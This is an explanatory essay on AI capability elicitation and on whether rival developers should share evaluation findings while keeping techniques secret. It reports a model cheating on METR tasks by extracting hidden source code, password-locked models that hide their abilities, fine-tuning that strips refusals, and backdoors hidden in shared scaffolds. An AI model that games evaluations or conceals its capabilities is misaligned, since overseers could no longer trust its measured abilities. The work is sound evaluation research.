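# Sharing elicitation results but not elicitation techniques: a proposed line for safety collaboration between rival AI developers

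## What capability elicitation is and what the proposed line would separate

Capability elicitation means drawing out the best performance an AI model can reach on a task. Engineers do it after the main training run by wording requests better, building software around the model, or training it a little further. The companies that build the most capable models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, use it to improve their products and to estimate, before putting a model on sale, how much harm a determined person could do with it.

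That double use complicates cooperation on safety between these companies. Each would plan better if it knew what the others' models could do, but none wants to teach a competitor how to get more out of its models. Under one proposal, developers would share what they had learned about particular models, for instance that a certain model can break into a certain kind of computer system, but keep to themselves the general techniques that brought the ability out.

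### Why a raw score understates a model

When a tester gives a language model an exam question and grades the answer, the raw score depends on the model, but also on how the tester phrased the question, whether the model could run a calculation, and how many tries it had. METR (2024), a non-profit that tests models for dangerous abilities, gives an example in its guidelines for evaluators in which a bug in the test software cuts the task instructions short. The model fails, but the tester learns nothing about the model from that failure.

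The easiest remedy is prompting, which means changing only the text the model receives. A model may fail a research task because it has the wrong date or misunderstands how its search tool works. A few fixed lines at the top of every prompt give it the right date and explain the tool.

A scaffold is the software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a working loop. The model proposes an action, the scaffold carries it out, and the result goes back to the model as new text. People in the field call a model inside a scaffold an agent. METR describes agents that submit an answer without checking it, with most of their budget unspent. Testers set this budget in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A scaffold can show the model its remaining budget and remind it to check its answer. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK government's AI Security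 Institute (AISI), lists more elaborate scaffolds. Some collect many candidate answers and pick the best, and in others several copies of a model criticise each other's work.

Fine-tuning changes the model itself through further training on a small, chosen set of data or tasks. For example, a chatbot trained to refuse requests for help with hacking scores close to zero on a hacking test. METR expects that a small amount of fine-tuning would remove most such refusals, and the score would then reflect the model's skill. Someone who stole the model could fine-tune it in the same way, so the original score would understate the danger.

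Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds research on AI risk, calls all of these post-training enhancements. According to research cited by UK AISI, they can improve a model as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would.

METR sorts failures by how readily they can be fixed. "Spurious" failures, such as the truncated instructions or the refusals, have an easy fix that also works on nearly every other task. "Tradeoffs" have a fix that helps on one task but may hurt on others. For example, an agent that carefully checks every step can run out of tokens. "Real" failures, such as wrong reasoning about a tricky technical concept, have no obvious fix. METR tells evaluators to correct every spurious failure, even in the middle of the final test, and to leave real ones uncorrected once an honest effort to fix them on practice tasks has failed. It offered the scheme as informed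 guesswork and had not yet used it in a full evaluation. Spurious failures matter most for the proposal because a rival could readily use a fix that works almost everywhere, though a competent rival has often already found it.

The best performance that evaluators report after all this is called the capability ceiling, though the model may be capable of more. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's rulebook for severe risks, treats any one-time elicitation result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", since scaffolds and techniques keep improving. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's statement of its safety strategy, Shah, Irpan and colleagues concede that some further improvement will always be available, which leaves evaluators with no clear point at which to stop. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and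 cannot do* (2024) argues that no principled method exists for telling whether evaluators have elicited everything a model can do, so a failed test is weak evidence that the model lacks the ability.

To study this problem, *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) fine-tuned models to imitate a weaker model unless the prompt contained a password. Ordinary prompting then showed only the weaker performance, and the paper measured how much of the hidden performance various kinds of fine-tuning could recover without the password. Evaluators of other models have no password and don't know whether one exists. As a substitute, METR has evaluators state that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and ideally a second team then tries to improve it. A reported ceiling therefore depends partly on the model and partly on the skill and patience of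 the people who tested it.

### Why safety testing depends on elicitation

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could give serious help with severe harm, such as a biological or cyber attack. Testers cannot ethically check whether an amateur with a chatbot can build a biological weapon, so they use substitutes. Shah and colleagues list several: multiple-choice questions on hazardous technical knowledge, tasks in which an agent attempts parts of an attack, and trials that measure how far people get on a difficult task with a model's help.

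Elicitation results matter because developers have tied their precautions to them. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all published frameworks that name dangerous capabilities in advance and link them to safeguards or further assessment, according to *Frontier Capability Assessments*, a report from the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own safety body. OpenAI's framework, which OpenAI (2026) still describes as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks, has two levels. In biology and chemistry, a model is High if it gives meaningful help to a novice with basic technical training in creating a known threat. OpenAI must then keep tight security around the model and have strong safeguards against misuse in place before releasing it. A model is Critical if, for example, it could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI then commits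 to halting further development until it has specified adequate safeguards.

These classifications can lead a developer to add safeguards or slow its work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published in July, rates all three models in that family High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, with safeguards matched to each model. A month later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reported preliminary evidence that Astra, a model the company had not yet released, might be Critical in cybersecurity. That evidence, together with a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, led OpenAI to slow its scaling. It paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks, put its largest planned run on hold, and expanded a monitoring system that uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the work it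 monitors.

Underestimating a model's capabilities does less harm to the developer than overestimating them, but more harm to everyone else. Suppose evaluators use a clumsy scaffold, the model scores below the threshold, and the company releases it with ordinary protections. Four months later an outsider publishes a better scaffold, and the model turns out to have been above the threshold all along. Shah and colleagues cite this risk as a reason to put strong effort into elicitation before release. If the company had published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), it could not add the missing protections afterwards. The Frontier Model Forum advises developers to leave a margin for better techniques or to treat an assessment as valid only for a limited time.

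Critics think companies fall well short of this. *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* argues that poor elicitation often leads evaluations to underestimate what models can do. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports a similar weakness in academic papers, which often leave out the information a reader would need to put a claim about what "AI" can or cannot do in context.

### The proposal

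No single author or official text sets out the proposed line. The account below reconstructs it from documents that each contain part of it.

The closest precursor is Paul Christiano's 2023 essay *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*. Christiano, who founded the research group whose evaluation team became METR, argued for sharing test tasks, the results of evaluating particular agents, and accounts of what those agents did well and badly. He included information about agent design only where it is "hard to decouple from evaluation results". This is nearly the proposed line, but he was less worried about crossing it than a company would be. He tentatively guessed that better agents were good for safety on balance, and he wanted his own evaluation team to publish more detail about its agents than it had.

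The other half of the proposal, withholding techniques, appears more in company policy than in arguments for it. OpenAI promises to publish its dangerous-capability test results for major releases but reserves the right to redact or summarise them to protect intellectual property.

The proposal separates elicitation findings from elicitation methods. A finding is a result about one named model, such as its score, its ceiling, or whether it crossed a danger threshold. A method is a technique for raising performance that engineers can reuse, possibly on other models. Developers would share findings freely with rivals but keep methods in-house, because methods count as capability work, the research that makes models more capable and on which developers compete.

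Under the proposal, a developer would share findings with a rival, such as "Model X solved 60% of these hacking tasks after elicitation", but not the methods used to obtain them. The method behind this result might be an agent scaffold that gives the model a command line and a debugger, starts twenty attempts at once, has a second copy of the model discard the unpromising ones, and condenses the notes from the rest whenever they grow too long.

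An elicitation result can be informative even without the technique behind it. On a public test of finding and exploiting software flaws, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5% of one common type. Project Naptime, an effort by Google security researchers, then built a new scaffold with which the same model exploited 71% at the first attempt. The researchers published their approach. Under the proposed line, they would have shared only the 71% result, which would still have shown other developers that the earlier figure was far too low.

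Rivals have reasons to want such an arrangement. Their models tend to reach similar abilities within months of each other, so a finding about one company's model gives the others early warning about their own. Christiano argues that developers who underestimate their systems will underinvest in precautions. Some companies' rules also take rivals' results into account. When OpenAI's internal safety group judges whether its safeguards are sufficient, it reviews the risk that other developers' models already pose. Shared findings need not always lead to more caution, because the framework allows OpenAI to relax its own requirements if a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable protections. OpenAI must first confirm this rigorously, acknowledge the change publicly, and stay more protective than the rival.

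Developers have a commercial reason to withhold their methods. A scaffold that keeps an agent on track through a long hacking task will very likely do the same for a long programming task, which customers pay for. The two kinds of work also involve some of the same people. The Frontier Model Forum advises those who run safety assessments to work closely with post-training teams, the engineers who tune the model for release. METR published some baseline agents with its guidelines and said it expected the large developers to have significantly better ones, with stronger browsing tools and better ways of managing a long task. A company that shared those techniques would be giving away part of its product. It would also have to consider competition law, which restricts what rivals may tell each other.

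Some people concerned with safety want techniques shared too. UK AISI calls for shared elicitation practices across the safety, security and wider capabilities communities, with common tools and places to exchange both techniques and results. On this view, withholding a method weakens everyone else's safety tests.

The proposal holds up only if three claims are true.

1. Findings can be separated from methods. A developer must be able to pass on the 60% without passing on how it got there, and the number must still be worth having. Open Philanthropy asks researchers who build new tests to document the scaffold, the prompts and any other enhancements behind a result, because a score without its conditions is hard to interpret. Those conditions are a good part of the method.

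2. Findings are harmless to share. The news that a model can do something dangerous must not itself do much to speed up competitors or help attackers. Christiano, who favours sharing, accepts that people who learn they have underestimated models may respond by investing more in them.

3. Methods are what speeds rivals up. If competitors already know the important techniques, or if a technique tuned to one model does little for another, then secrecy protects very little and still leaves other developers' safety tests weaker than they could be. UK AISI, with its own testing teams in mind, describes current elicitation methods as often "poorly transferable across models and tasks".

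## Arguments for sharing results and withholding techniques

Writers on AI safety have argued at length for sharing elicitation findings. Fewer have argued for withholding methods, and their reasons are partly commercial.

### Why shared findings might lower risk

In his 2023 essay, Christiano accepted that releasing evaluation results, and whatever details of agent design came with them, might draw more money into AI, but he argued that the release would still lower the risk.

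Christiano argued that a company that underrates its model will spend too little on security, because how well it should guard the model against theft depends on what a thief could do with it. Even a careful company can underrate its model, for example by assuming that the model cannot tell a test from real use. He also expected evidence of dangerous capabilities to influence governments more than anything short of a disaster, such as an AI system taking over a data centre. He thought clear evidence would also leave people fewer ways to defend reckless policies. He guessed that a realistic improvement in understanding could cut the risk by tens of percent.

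He acknowledged that sharing results might lead people who had underrated the models to invest more, and that better tests might show researchers what to fix. He put the benefits at five to ten times these drawbacks, but called the figure a wild guess. He argued that the enthusiasts were already spending so fast that shortages of computing power and trained people held them back. Progress had come mainly from larger scale and greater efficiency, neither of which requires detailed knowledge of what models get wrong. People who build language models already have a good feel for their abilities, so written results mostly inform everyone else.

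If insiders learn the least, an exchange confined to rival developers loses much of the benefit, because policymakers and outside researchers never see the results. Christiano argues for publication, but his point about precautions also applies to a private exchange, and it still matters when one company has spent months testing for an ability that another has never looked for. UK AISI also thinks elicitation experiments may be an inexpensive way to forecast what future models will do, so a heavily elicited score from one company could warn the others about their own next models.

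Commenters criticized the essay from both sides. One noted that it assumes the next jump in capability will not be catastrophic, since otherwise the extra understanding would come too late to help. Another asked what evaluators should do if their analysis happened to produce a large improvement over the best existing systems, and wanted them to be ready to reconsider. On the other side, a commenter argued that secrecy can backfire because safety researchers remain uninformed while capability researchers talk freely. Early autonomous agents surprised many people who worked on AI safety, though some had expected them.

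One commenter agreed with sharing the findings but worried that companies would compete for the best score on a dangerous-capability test in order to advertise their models. The commenter suggested publishing only the best result on each task across all the models tested. Someone replying for ARC Evals, the team that later became METR, said the team had published the number of agents that completed each task, which had much the same effect. Rival developers could not easily do this when exchanging results, because a company told only that "some model" had a dangerous capability would have little idea whose safeguards to worry about.

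### Whether the argument extends to methods

Christiano was also relaxed about improving agents, for two reasons. An agent built from a language model and a scaffold works in steps that people can read, so at any given level of ability he preferred a weaker model in a better scaffold to a stronger model in a plain one. He also worried about an "overhang" of easy improvements that nobody has made yet. If investors later put a lot of money into agents, engineers will make all those improvements at once, and abilities will jump.

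The overhang argument comes down to a small calculation. Suppose better agents bring AI progress forward by one day now. Some of those improvements would have come later anyway, so later progress slows by a fraction *c* of a day. If a day of preparation later is worth *v* times a day now, the net gain, measured in today's days, is

*cv* − 1.

Christiano guessed that *c* was about 0.5 and *v* about 2. He thought *v* was much higher in many cases, because he expected safety research and policy to speed up as the systems became visibly dangerous. His central guesses give 0.5 × 2 − 1 = 0. He was sympathetic to any value of *c* from 0 to 0.9. If *v* is 2, the world gains 0.8 of a day when *c* is 0.9 and loses 0.6 of a day when *c* is 0.2. He tentatively favoured better agents but said he would hesitate to speed up their development on purpose.

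Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, gave the most substantial reply. He expected developers to train agents end to end, rewarding them for results in complicated environments, which he thought was among the worst ways to build agents that people can check and control. The readable steps that reassured Christiano would then matter less and less. Christiano answered that step-by-step reasoning and tool use already contributed a great deal and would contribute more, and he offered to bet on it. He also revised the essay to make clear that he meant knowledge of scaffolding and was not defending better end-to-end training.

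Both predictions have held up fairly well. A later commenter cited measurements in which tools helped more as models grew, as Christiano had expected. But reinforcement learning, the kind of training Habryka had in mind, has become so central that pausing it for two weeks was one of OpenAI's main steps when it slowed its scaling in August 2026. The growth of reinforcement learning weakens Christiano's defence of sharing methods that involve training. It does not affect his case for sharing findings, and Habryka agreed from the start that sharing information about capabilities was good overall.

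Another commenter said that readers could reject the argument about agents and still support substantial sharing of evaluations, provided that evaluators took great care not to leak "capabilities secrets". That is close to the proposed line. Christiano agreed that either reason was enough by itself. A later reviewer of the essay drew a different boundary from it, summarizing that techniques for training the base model are bad to share, while evaluation results, scaffolding, prompting and post-training techniques are fine. Developers could then share most elicitation methods with rivals.

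ARC Evals was more cautious in practice than Christiano wanted. He remarked that its published account of testing GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude left out the transcripts, the details of the agents, and any detailed discussion of their strengths and weaknesses. *Managing risks of our own work*, which ARC Evals posted in August 2023, explains the team's reasons. Auto-GPT's creator had said that a description of the team's tests in OpenAI's GPT-4 documentation inspired him to build that early open-source agent. The team thought someone would soon have built a similar project anyway. Its best guess was that fuller publication would reduce risk, but some reviewers of the draft had significant concerns, and the team chose caution for the time being.

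The Auto-GPT case is one anecdote, but it concerns a description of tests, which the proposed line would treat as fairly safe. ARC Evals also withheld material from a different audience. It kept material from the public and undertook to share some of it with AI companies and policymakers, whereas the proposal would withhold methods from the companies in particular. The audiences differ because the fears differ. METR's *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*, a page on the team's internal oversight, warns that publishing full details of its methods could make harmful capabilities easier to develop. A company withholding a scaffold from a competitor mostly fears losing customers. By March 2024 METR was publishing elicitation guidance for anyone to use, including advice to test several fine-tuned versions or scaffolds and report on the strongest.

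### Proving good elicitation without disclosing it

If companies keep their methods private, other people need some reason to trust their findings. In September 2024, Zach Stein-Perlman, who tracks companies' safety practices on the site AI Lab Watch, recommended that companies publish their results and test questions. Where the questions are dangerous, as in biology, he recommended publishing a small sample and offering more privately to other companies, governments and auditors. He also said companies should describe their elicitation in enough detail for an observer to judge how powerful it was. He called releasing the scaffold or the techniques behind it "supererogatory", meaning good but beyond what duty requires.

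A company that keeps its scaffold secret has to show that the scaffold works. It can run the same model in the best open-source scaffold and compare the scores, or test its own scaffold on a public benchmark such as SWE-bench, a set of real programming problems on which other scaffolds have known results. A commenter objected that a strong private scaffold could skew the results, but Stein-Perlman replied that stronger scaffolding makes an evaluation better. The company need only show that it did at least as well as some public baseline. OpenAI had partly done this for its o1 model by reporting results from an open scaffold called Agentless.

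Comparing a private scaffold with public ones answers much of the worry that a score is meaningless without its method, since a reader who knows the public baseline can tell whether the private result is at least competent. The comparison works less well for specialised dangers. A scaffold that beats the open ones at programming may be poor at troubleshooting a laboratory procedure, and biology has fewer public baselines. The comparison also doesn't show whether the company fine-tuned the model on similar tasks. Stein-Perlman listed such training as a bonus, but another commenter considered it essential to any serious attempt to measure what a model can do.

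Stein-Perlman allowed secrecy because companies might want to preserve their advantage, and added that sharing elicitation techniques seemed fine for safety. So he permits the proposed line without accepting the main argument for it, that methods are dangerous to pass on. A month later, AI Lab Watch's *What AI companies should do* came closer to that argument by telling companies not to publish work that boosts "black-box capabilities", especially work on training, unless it improves safety, though it made an allowance for Christiano's reasoning. It also suggested that companies could share some safety work only with each other, which would bring most of the benefit with little of the downside.

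In September 2024 Stein-Perlman thought the question was moot, because companies' elicitation in dangerous-capability tests looked basic and used no powerful secret techniques. Soon afterwards, Anthropic gave this view some support by acknowledging that some of its evaluations had lacked standard steps, such as asking the model to reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts, though it believed the effect was small.

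His review of June 2025, *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, found much the same. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Anthropic measured 0.21 for its Claude Sonnet 3.6 model, while METR measured 0.51 for the same model. Anthropic cautioned that the scores were not directly comparable. The next version of the model gained 0.03 in Anthropic's own tests, a tenth of the gap between the two testers. Google DeepMind's score on its one test of AI research ability rose from about 0.15 to about 0.72 when the company recalculated it to allow several attempts, a change that requires no trade secret.

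Stein-Perlman chose these examples because they were bad, and he noted that companies hide most of their elicitation, so the visible part may not be typical. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared the reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro against a common reporting standard. Each contained useful details that the others lacked, but none did well at detailing the elicitation conditions.

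The premise was therefore reasonable until mid-2025. It is a weaker basis for a rule in late 2026, because it would stop being true as soon as companies followed Stein-Perlman's own advice. Once post-training teams use their product techniques in safety tests, as the Frontier Model Forum's advice implies they should, a full account of a test discloses those techniques, and companies have to decide whether to share them.

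### What a rival could gain

A draft report on safety collaboration between AI companies, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in early 2024, sorts practices by how widely companies should share them. It recommends making most practices public so that every developer can use them, sharing riskier ones within an industry body, and possibly exchanging the riskiest directly between a few firms. This follows the example of cybersecurity, where professionals publish general advice and share the details of how to carry it out in smaller groups.

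The draft rates model evaluations high both for the safety they would add and for the harm that collaborating on them could cause. It groups them with alignment techniques (methods for making a model behave as its developers intend) among the riskier practices. It rates risk assessments, third-party audits and staff background checks low for harm. The ratings are the author's own judgement and aren't entirely consistent. The text lists safety incident reporting among the low-risk practices, but the table rates its potential for harm as high.

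The draft raises the concern that evaluations may alert other laboratories to abilities that are dangerous and commercially useful. The finding itself does this. If one company tells another that its model can now find flaws in unfamiliar software without help, the second company learns that the ability is within reach and worth paying for, even if it learns nothing about the scaffold used to elicit it. The release of ChatGPT in 2022 seems to have had this effect on a large scale, setting off a rush of investment by showing what a product could do. The draft still concludes that collaboration on evaluations could be worthwhile, at least up to a point.

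A rival can use a shared technique at once. DeepMind's 2022 paper on its Chinchilla model, which showed how to divide a training budget between a larger model and more data, may have increased the number of organisations able to build powerful models. The paper described a training technique, but a good elicitation scaffold could spread in the same way and would cost less to copy.

The safety effect of rivals catching up depends on how the leader uses its lead. In an online discussion of whether American companies should have to share their algorithmic advances, one participant asked whether a company would spend more on safety if its competitors were further behind. If it would, withholding techniques gives it more time to take precautions. If it would use the lead to release better products sooner, withholding techniques protects its revenue and does little for anyone else.

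The same discussion raised two complications. Companies that had to share their advances might invest less in finding them, which could slow the field down. It might also be best for information to flow from the most reckless companies to the more careful ones, but not the other way. That would rule out an equal exchange of methods, though companies are unlikely to agree to be classed as reckless.

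### Four risks, applied to findings and to methods

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) analyses cooperation between hostile states, mainly the United States and China. It identifies four risks. Joint work could advance the most capable AI anywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other sensitive information, or give a partner an opening to do deliberate harm. The paper finds evaluation a harder area for cooperation than verification (ways to check claims about AI systems), but does not advise states against cooperating on evaluation. Companies have different aims from states and are bound by different laws, but the four risks apply to them well enough to test the proposed line.

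**Advancing the most capable AI.** Evaluations measure systems without improving them, so the authors thought cooperation on them unlikely to push the frontier forward directly. Sharing a finding still carries an indirect risk, because developers can end up competing to beat a hard test. Sharing a method can advance capabilities more, particularly when a company with good scaffolding gives it to a company with a better model, because neither could have built the combination alone.

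**Helping a rival catch up.** Bucknall and colleagues single out elicitation techniques as possibly "particularly sensitive", since a recipient could apply them directly to its own systems. Their example is the instruction to "think step by step", which improved language models' performance on many tasks and which some developers later built into their models' standing instructions. The method is easy to pass on, but it is a poor example of one worth hiding, since Christiano had pointed out that step-by-step prompting appeared several times independently within two months of GPT-3's release. A scaffold that took a team months of expensive trial runs may be harder to rediscover. Findings carry some of this risk too, because a numerical test of a dangerous ability gives anyone trying to build that ability a way to measure progress.

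**Exposing other sensitive information.** This risk concerns secrets outside AI. For instance, researchers may need to know a lot about a country's digital infrastructure to estimate how badly an AI system could damage it. Here, results can be more dangerous to share than techniques, the reverse of what the proposed line assumes. If a company reports that its model can break into a certain make of industrial controller, every reader learns which controller is weak, whereas they would learn nothing about controllers from a general technique for keeping an agent's notes in order. A policy of sharing results freely would need an exception for such cases, perhaps a delay until the manufacturer has fixed the flaw.

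Collaboration can give a partner an opening to do harm. Joint testing may require a company to give its partner privileged access to its models and test systems, which the partner could tamper with. Sharing written findings or descriptions of methods requires no such access. Sharing code is riskier, because a rival's scaffold would run on the recipient's machines and could hide a backdoor. More subtly, a company could understate its model's score so that competitors relax, and competitors who don't know the method would struggle to repeat the test. An outside evaluator that both sides trust could repeat it for them.

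The first two of the four risks favour withholding methods, while the other two give no clear support for it. Together, they do not justify withholding every method. Bucknall and colleagues recount that in the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic design of devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation. Both countries gained from fewer accidents, and the early devices were simple enough to explain without revealing anything sensitive about the weapons. Some elicitation methods could be shared for similar reasons. For example, a fix for a test that wrongly records a refusal as an inability makes everyone's safety testing more accurate and gives a competitor almost no commercial benefit. The same argument does not support sharing a scaffold that keeps an agent working for a week, because the scaffold would have commercial value.

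### Calls in 2026 to exchange methods

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (August 2026) treats better evaluation of dangerous capabilities as a shared global interest that may become critical within several months. It also warns that most evaluations underestimate the worst a model could do, which is a serious problem for sharing results without techniques. If one developer elicits a model's capabilities badly and reports a low score, the others are falsely reassured, and better methods would be needed to correct the error.

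*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (November 2026) recommends that cooperation begin with "methodological exchange and joint evaluations" and work gradually towards results that different parties can compare. It asks evaluators to separate a model's harmful abilities from the risk that remains after safeguards, which would make one company's findings easier for another to interpret. Companies could exchange methodology in a narrow sense, by agreeing on test design and reporting, without sharing any scaffolds. Joint evaluations are harder to reconcile with the proposed line, because a developer that uses its best scaffold shows a competitor how it works, while withholding the scaffold produces a score that is too low.

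## How much of the technique a reported result reveals

A company that leaves its best scaffold out of a joint test will report a lower score for the same model. To see how far a score depends on the testers' choices, write *S*(*M*, *T*) for the score of model *M* under technique *T*. Here *T* covers everything the testers chose: the prompt, the scaffold, any fine-tuning, the number of attempts and the token budget. Testers try several techniques, *T*₁ to *Tₙ*, and report the best result as the model's ceiling:

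*C*(*M*) = max [*S*(*M*, *T*₁), …, *S*(*M*, *Tₙ*)]

Trying another technique can raise *C*(*M*) but cannot lower it. This ceiling is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and it rises when someone finds a better technique, even though the model is the same. Shah and colleagues concede that testers can always find some further improvement, and suggest aiming for roughly the effort a motivated attacker would make. Outdoing every likely attacker would be safer, but they doubt it would be a good use of effort, and they leave open how much effort is enough.

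Small shortfalls compound quickly. *Frontier Lag* gives an example in which nine separate choices, such as the tools or the prompt, each lower the score by 10%. If the choices don't interact, the final score is only 39% of what the model could reach. Real choices do interact, and a good one can make up for a bad one, so the figure is only a rough guide.

The lower bound also assumes that every success is genuine. This was a problem in June, when METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to estimate its time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, in one case by extracting hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a horizon of about 11 hours. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270.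 METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

Kaur (2026) argues in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that an observed rate of harmful behaviour depends on the model, the elicitation procedure, the scoring rule, the threat testers have in mind and how they sample. Changing any of the last four changes the rate even if the model stays the same.

Some of these choices have no commercial value, so a company can disclose them freely. One example is the answer format used for the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to troubleshoot laboratory protocols. OpenAI let its models choose a single answer, and its o3 model scored 59%, the same as the older o1. SecureBio, which designed the test, later required models to pick every correct answer, and o3 then beat o1 by 44% to 35%. The two versions also had slightly different questions, according to *What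 do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* A rival needs to know the answer format to interpret the 59%, and knowing it gives the rival no commercial advantage. The same is true of whether testers had switched on a model's reasoning mode. In the *Frontier Lag* audit, only 21% of the full-text papers on reasoning models disclosed this. Facts like these belong with the findings, even though they describe the method.

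### Comparing two companies' scores

Suppose company A reports that its model *X* scored 60 on a hacking test, and company B reports that its model *Y* scored 45 on the same test. All the numbers in this example are invented. A used its own technique *a*, and B used its own technique *b*. The 15-point difference splits into two parts:

*S*(*X*, *a*) − *S*(*Y*, *b*) = [*S*(*X*, *a*) − *S*(*Y*, *a*)] + [*S*(*Y*, *a*) − *S*(*Y*, *b*)]

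The left-hand bracket compares the two models under the same technique. The right-hand bracket measures how much B's testers missed in their own model. If *Y* would score 58 under A's technique, the models differ by only 2 points, and the other 13 come from A's better elicitation. B's safety team most needs to know about those 13 points, because they mean that its model is more dangerous than it thought. But B can't work them out from the published scores.

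A could run its technique on *Y* and tell B only the result, which the proposed line would allow because the result is about one named model. But if A reaches *Y* over the internet, every prompt that A's scaffold generates passes through B's servers, and B could reconstruct much of the technique from its logs. The companies would need a contract that forbids B from reading those logs, or a neutral tester that runs *Y* on its own machines.

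If *X* is on sale, B can also run it under its own technique, *b*. If *X* then scores 48, B knows that A's technique gets 12 points more from that model. METR's higher score for Claude Sonnet 3.6 may partly reflect such a gap. B's estimate will be wrong if A tested a private version of *X*, such as one without refusal training, or gave it a larger budget. Still, a company that publishes a score for a released model should assume that competent rivals can use it to estimate roughly how far its elicitation is ahead of theirs.

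### METR's procedure, step by step

METR's guidelines of March 2024 show how much work it takes to establish a ceiling, and how much of that work a reader would have to see to trust the ceiling. The first step is basic elicitation. Testers fine-tune the model to follow instructions, use tools and act as an agent. They give it at least a chance to reason step by step, a command line whose output it can read, and some way to handle tasks too long for its context window.

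Testers then work on a development set, a group of practice tasks. They read the failed runs, find the most important causes, fix what they can and run the tasks again. They must remove or work around every spurious failure, meaning one that is easily fixed. They can stop once they have dealt with all the other major types of failure, or with the five most important if new types keep appearing. METR warns against overfitting, which means tuning the agent so closely to the practice tasks that it does worse on others.

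They run the test set, which they have kept apart, only after this. When a spurious failure appears in the test, they may repair it and either rerun the task or continue from that point, or they may count the run as a success. They leave real failures alone. Some failures are tradeoffs, where the fix might hurt performance on other tasks. METR lets evaluators either patch these during the test or do their best on the practice tasks and accept what remains.

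It takes judgement to tell spurious failures from tradeoffs and real limitations. METR's signs that a failure is spurious include that an attentive person with no specialist knowledge can spot and correct it, and that it keeps recurring in the same direction. Examples are a model that always assumes the task must be easier than it looks, and an agent that writes instructions for a human instead of doing the job itself. An agent whose notes on its own work are too short to be useful is showing a tradeoff, because longer notes may leave it no room to finish. A model that struggles to use information from earlier in a long task has a real limitation, at least until someone builds a much better scaffold.

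How testers sort failures can change the result a great deal. In an invented test of 20 tasks, an agent succeeds at 8, for a raw score of 40%. Of its 12 failures, 5 are spurious, 3 are tradeoffs and 4 are real. If testers count the spurious failures as successes, the score is 65%, and if they also patch the tradeoffs successfully, it is 80%. METR's rules permit both 65% and 80%, so a developer that shares either number with a rival should also say how its testers treated tradeoffs.

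METR also asks testers to guard against manipulation. Repairing or excluding runs should not lower the total score, and a significantly lower score after such corrections is evidence that someone is gaming the test. A company could publish its scores from before and after the corrections so that readers can check this, without describing any techniques.

At the end, testers read every test run that fell short of the best possible score and write down why the agent failed. They list anything suspicious, such as a much higher score on the practice tasks than on the test set. They declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score by much and that any safety margin they used is large enough. A companion protocol from METR summarizes the standard as whether another team could "rapidly and predictably" improve the score.

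This declaration reveals no technique, which makes it attractive to a company with secrets, but it is a weaker assurance than it seems. METR requires testers to say only that no known approach would predictably bring large gains within a week. It accepts that another team might try a hundred strategies and find one that does. A team that knows few techniques can therefore sign honestly. Under the proposed line, B might declare that nothing more can be done with *Y* while A knows a technique that would add 13 points.

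METR's stronger safeguard is to have an outsider read the transcripts of the test runs and confirm that each failure has a written explanation and belongs in a category the rules allow. But the transcripts contain much of the technique.

### Successes need less explanation than failures

A reader needs far less detail about the elicitation technique when the finding is that a model *can* do something. If a company reports that its model broke into a particular system and another team reproduces the attack, the model has that ability, regardless of the scaffold used. A failure is informative only if the procedure would probably have revealed the ability in a model that had it.

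Kaur puts numbers on this. Let *q*₁ be the chance that one run of a procedure elicits harmful behaviour from a model of elevated risk, and *q*₀ the chance that it does so from a model of acceptable risk. If *n* independent runs all come back clean, the evidence for acceptable risk, in bits, is

*n* × |log₂ [(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]|

Each bit halves the odds that the model is dangerous. With *q*₁ = 0.9 and *q*₀ = 0.1, a single clean run gives 3.17 bits and divides the odds by nine. If the procedure makes safe models misbehave almost as often as dangerous ones, with *q*₀ = 0.85, five clean runs give only 2.92 bits. If *q*₀ is also 0.9, a clean run gives no evidence. A company using any of these procedures could truthfully say that its attack works on 90% of dangerous models and failed on this one.

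The values of *q*₁ and *q*₀ are properties of the method, so a rival who hears only that a model failed a test cannot tell how reassuring that is. The findings that are still informative without their methods are mostly those showing that a model has a dangerous ability. This is awkward for the proposed line, because these findings are also the most likely to encourage competitors to develop the same ability.

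A company might still share estimates of the two rates without sharing the procedure, by running it on models whose abilities are already known and reporting how often it succeeded. METR similarly tells testers to try their whole process on a reference model such as GPT-4, or on a password-locked model that is hiding its ability. Stein-Perlman's proposal to score a private scaffold on public benchmarks would partly serve the same purpose. None of these calibrations gives much evidence about an ability that no known model has, which is the case where a new model's failure matters most.

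*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, suggests another basis for trusting a low score. It treats elicitation as an attempt to set an upper bound on what particular people could do with a model. If the testers are more numerous and more skilled than the attackers they stand in for, their best result should exceed anything the attackers could achieve. This is compatible with the lower bound described above, because the testers' best result can fall short of the model's full capability and still exceed what a lone terrorist could get out of it.

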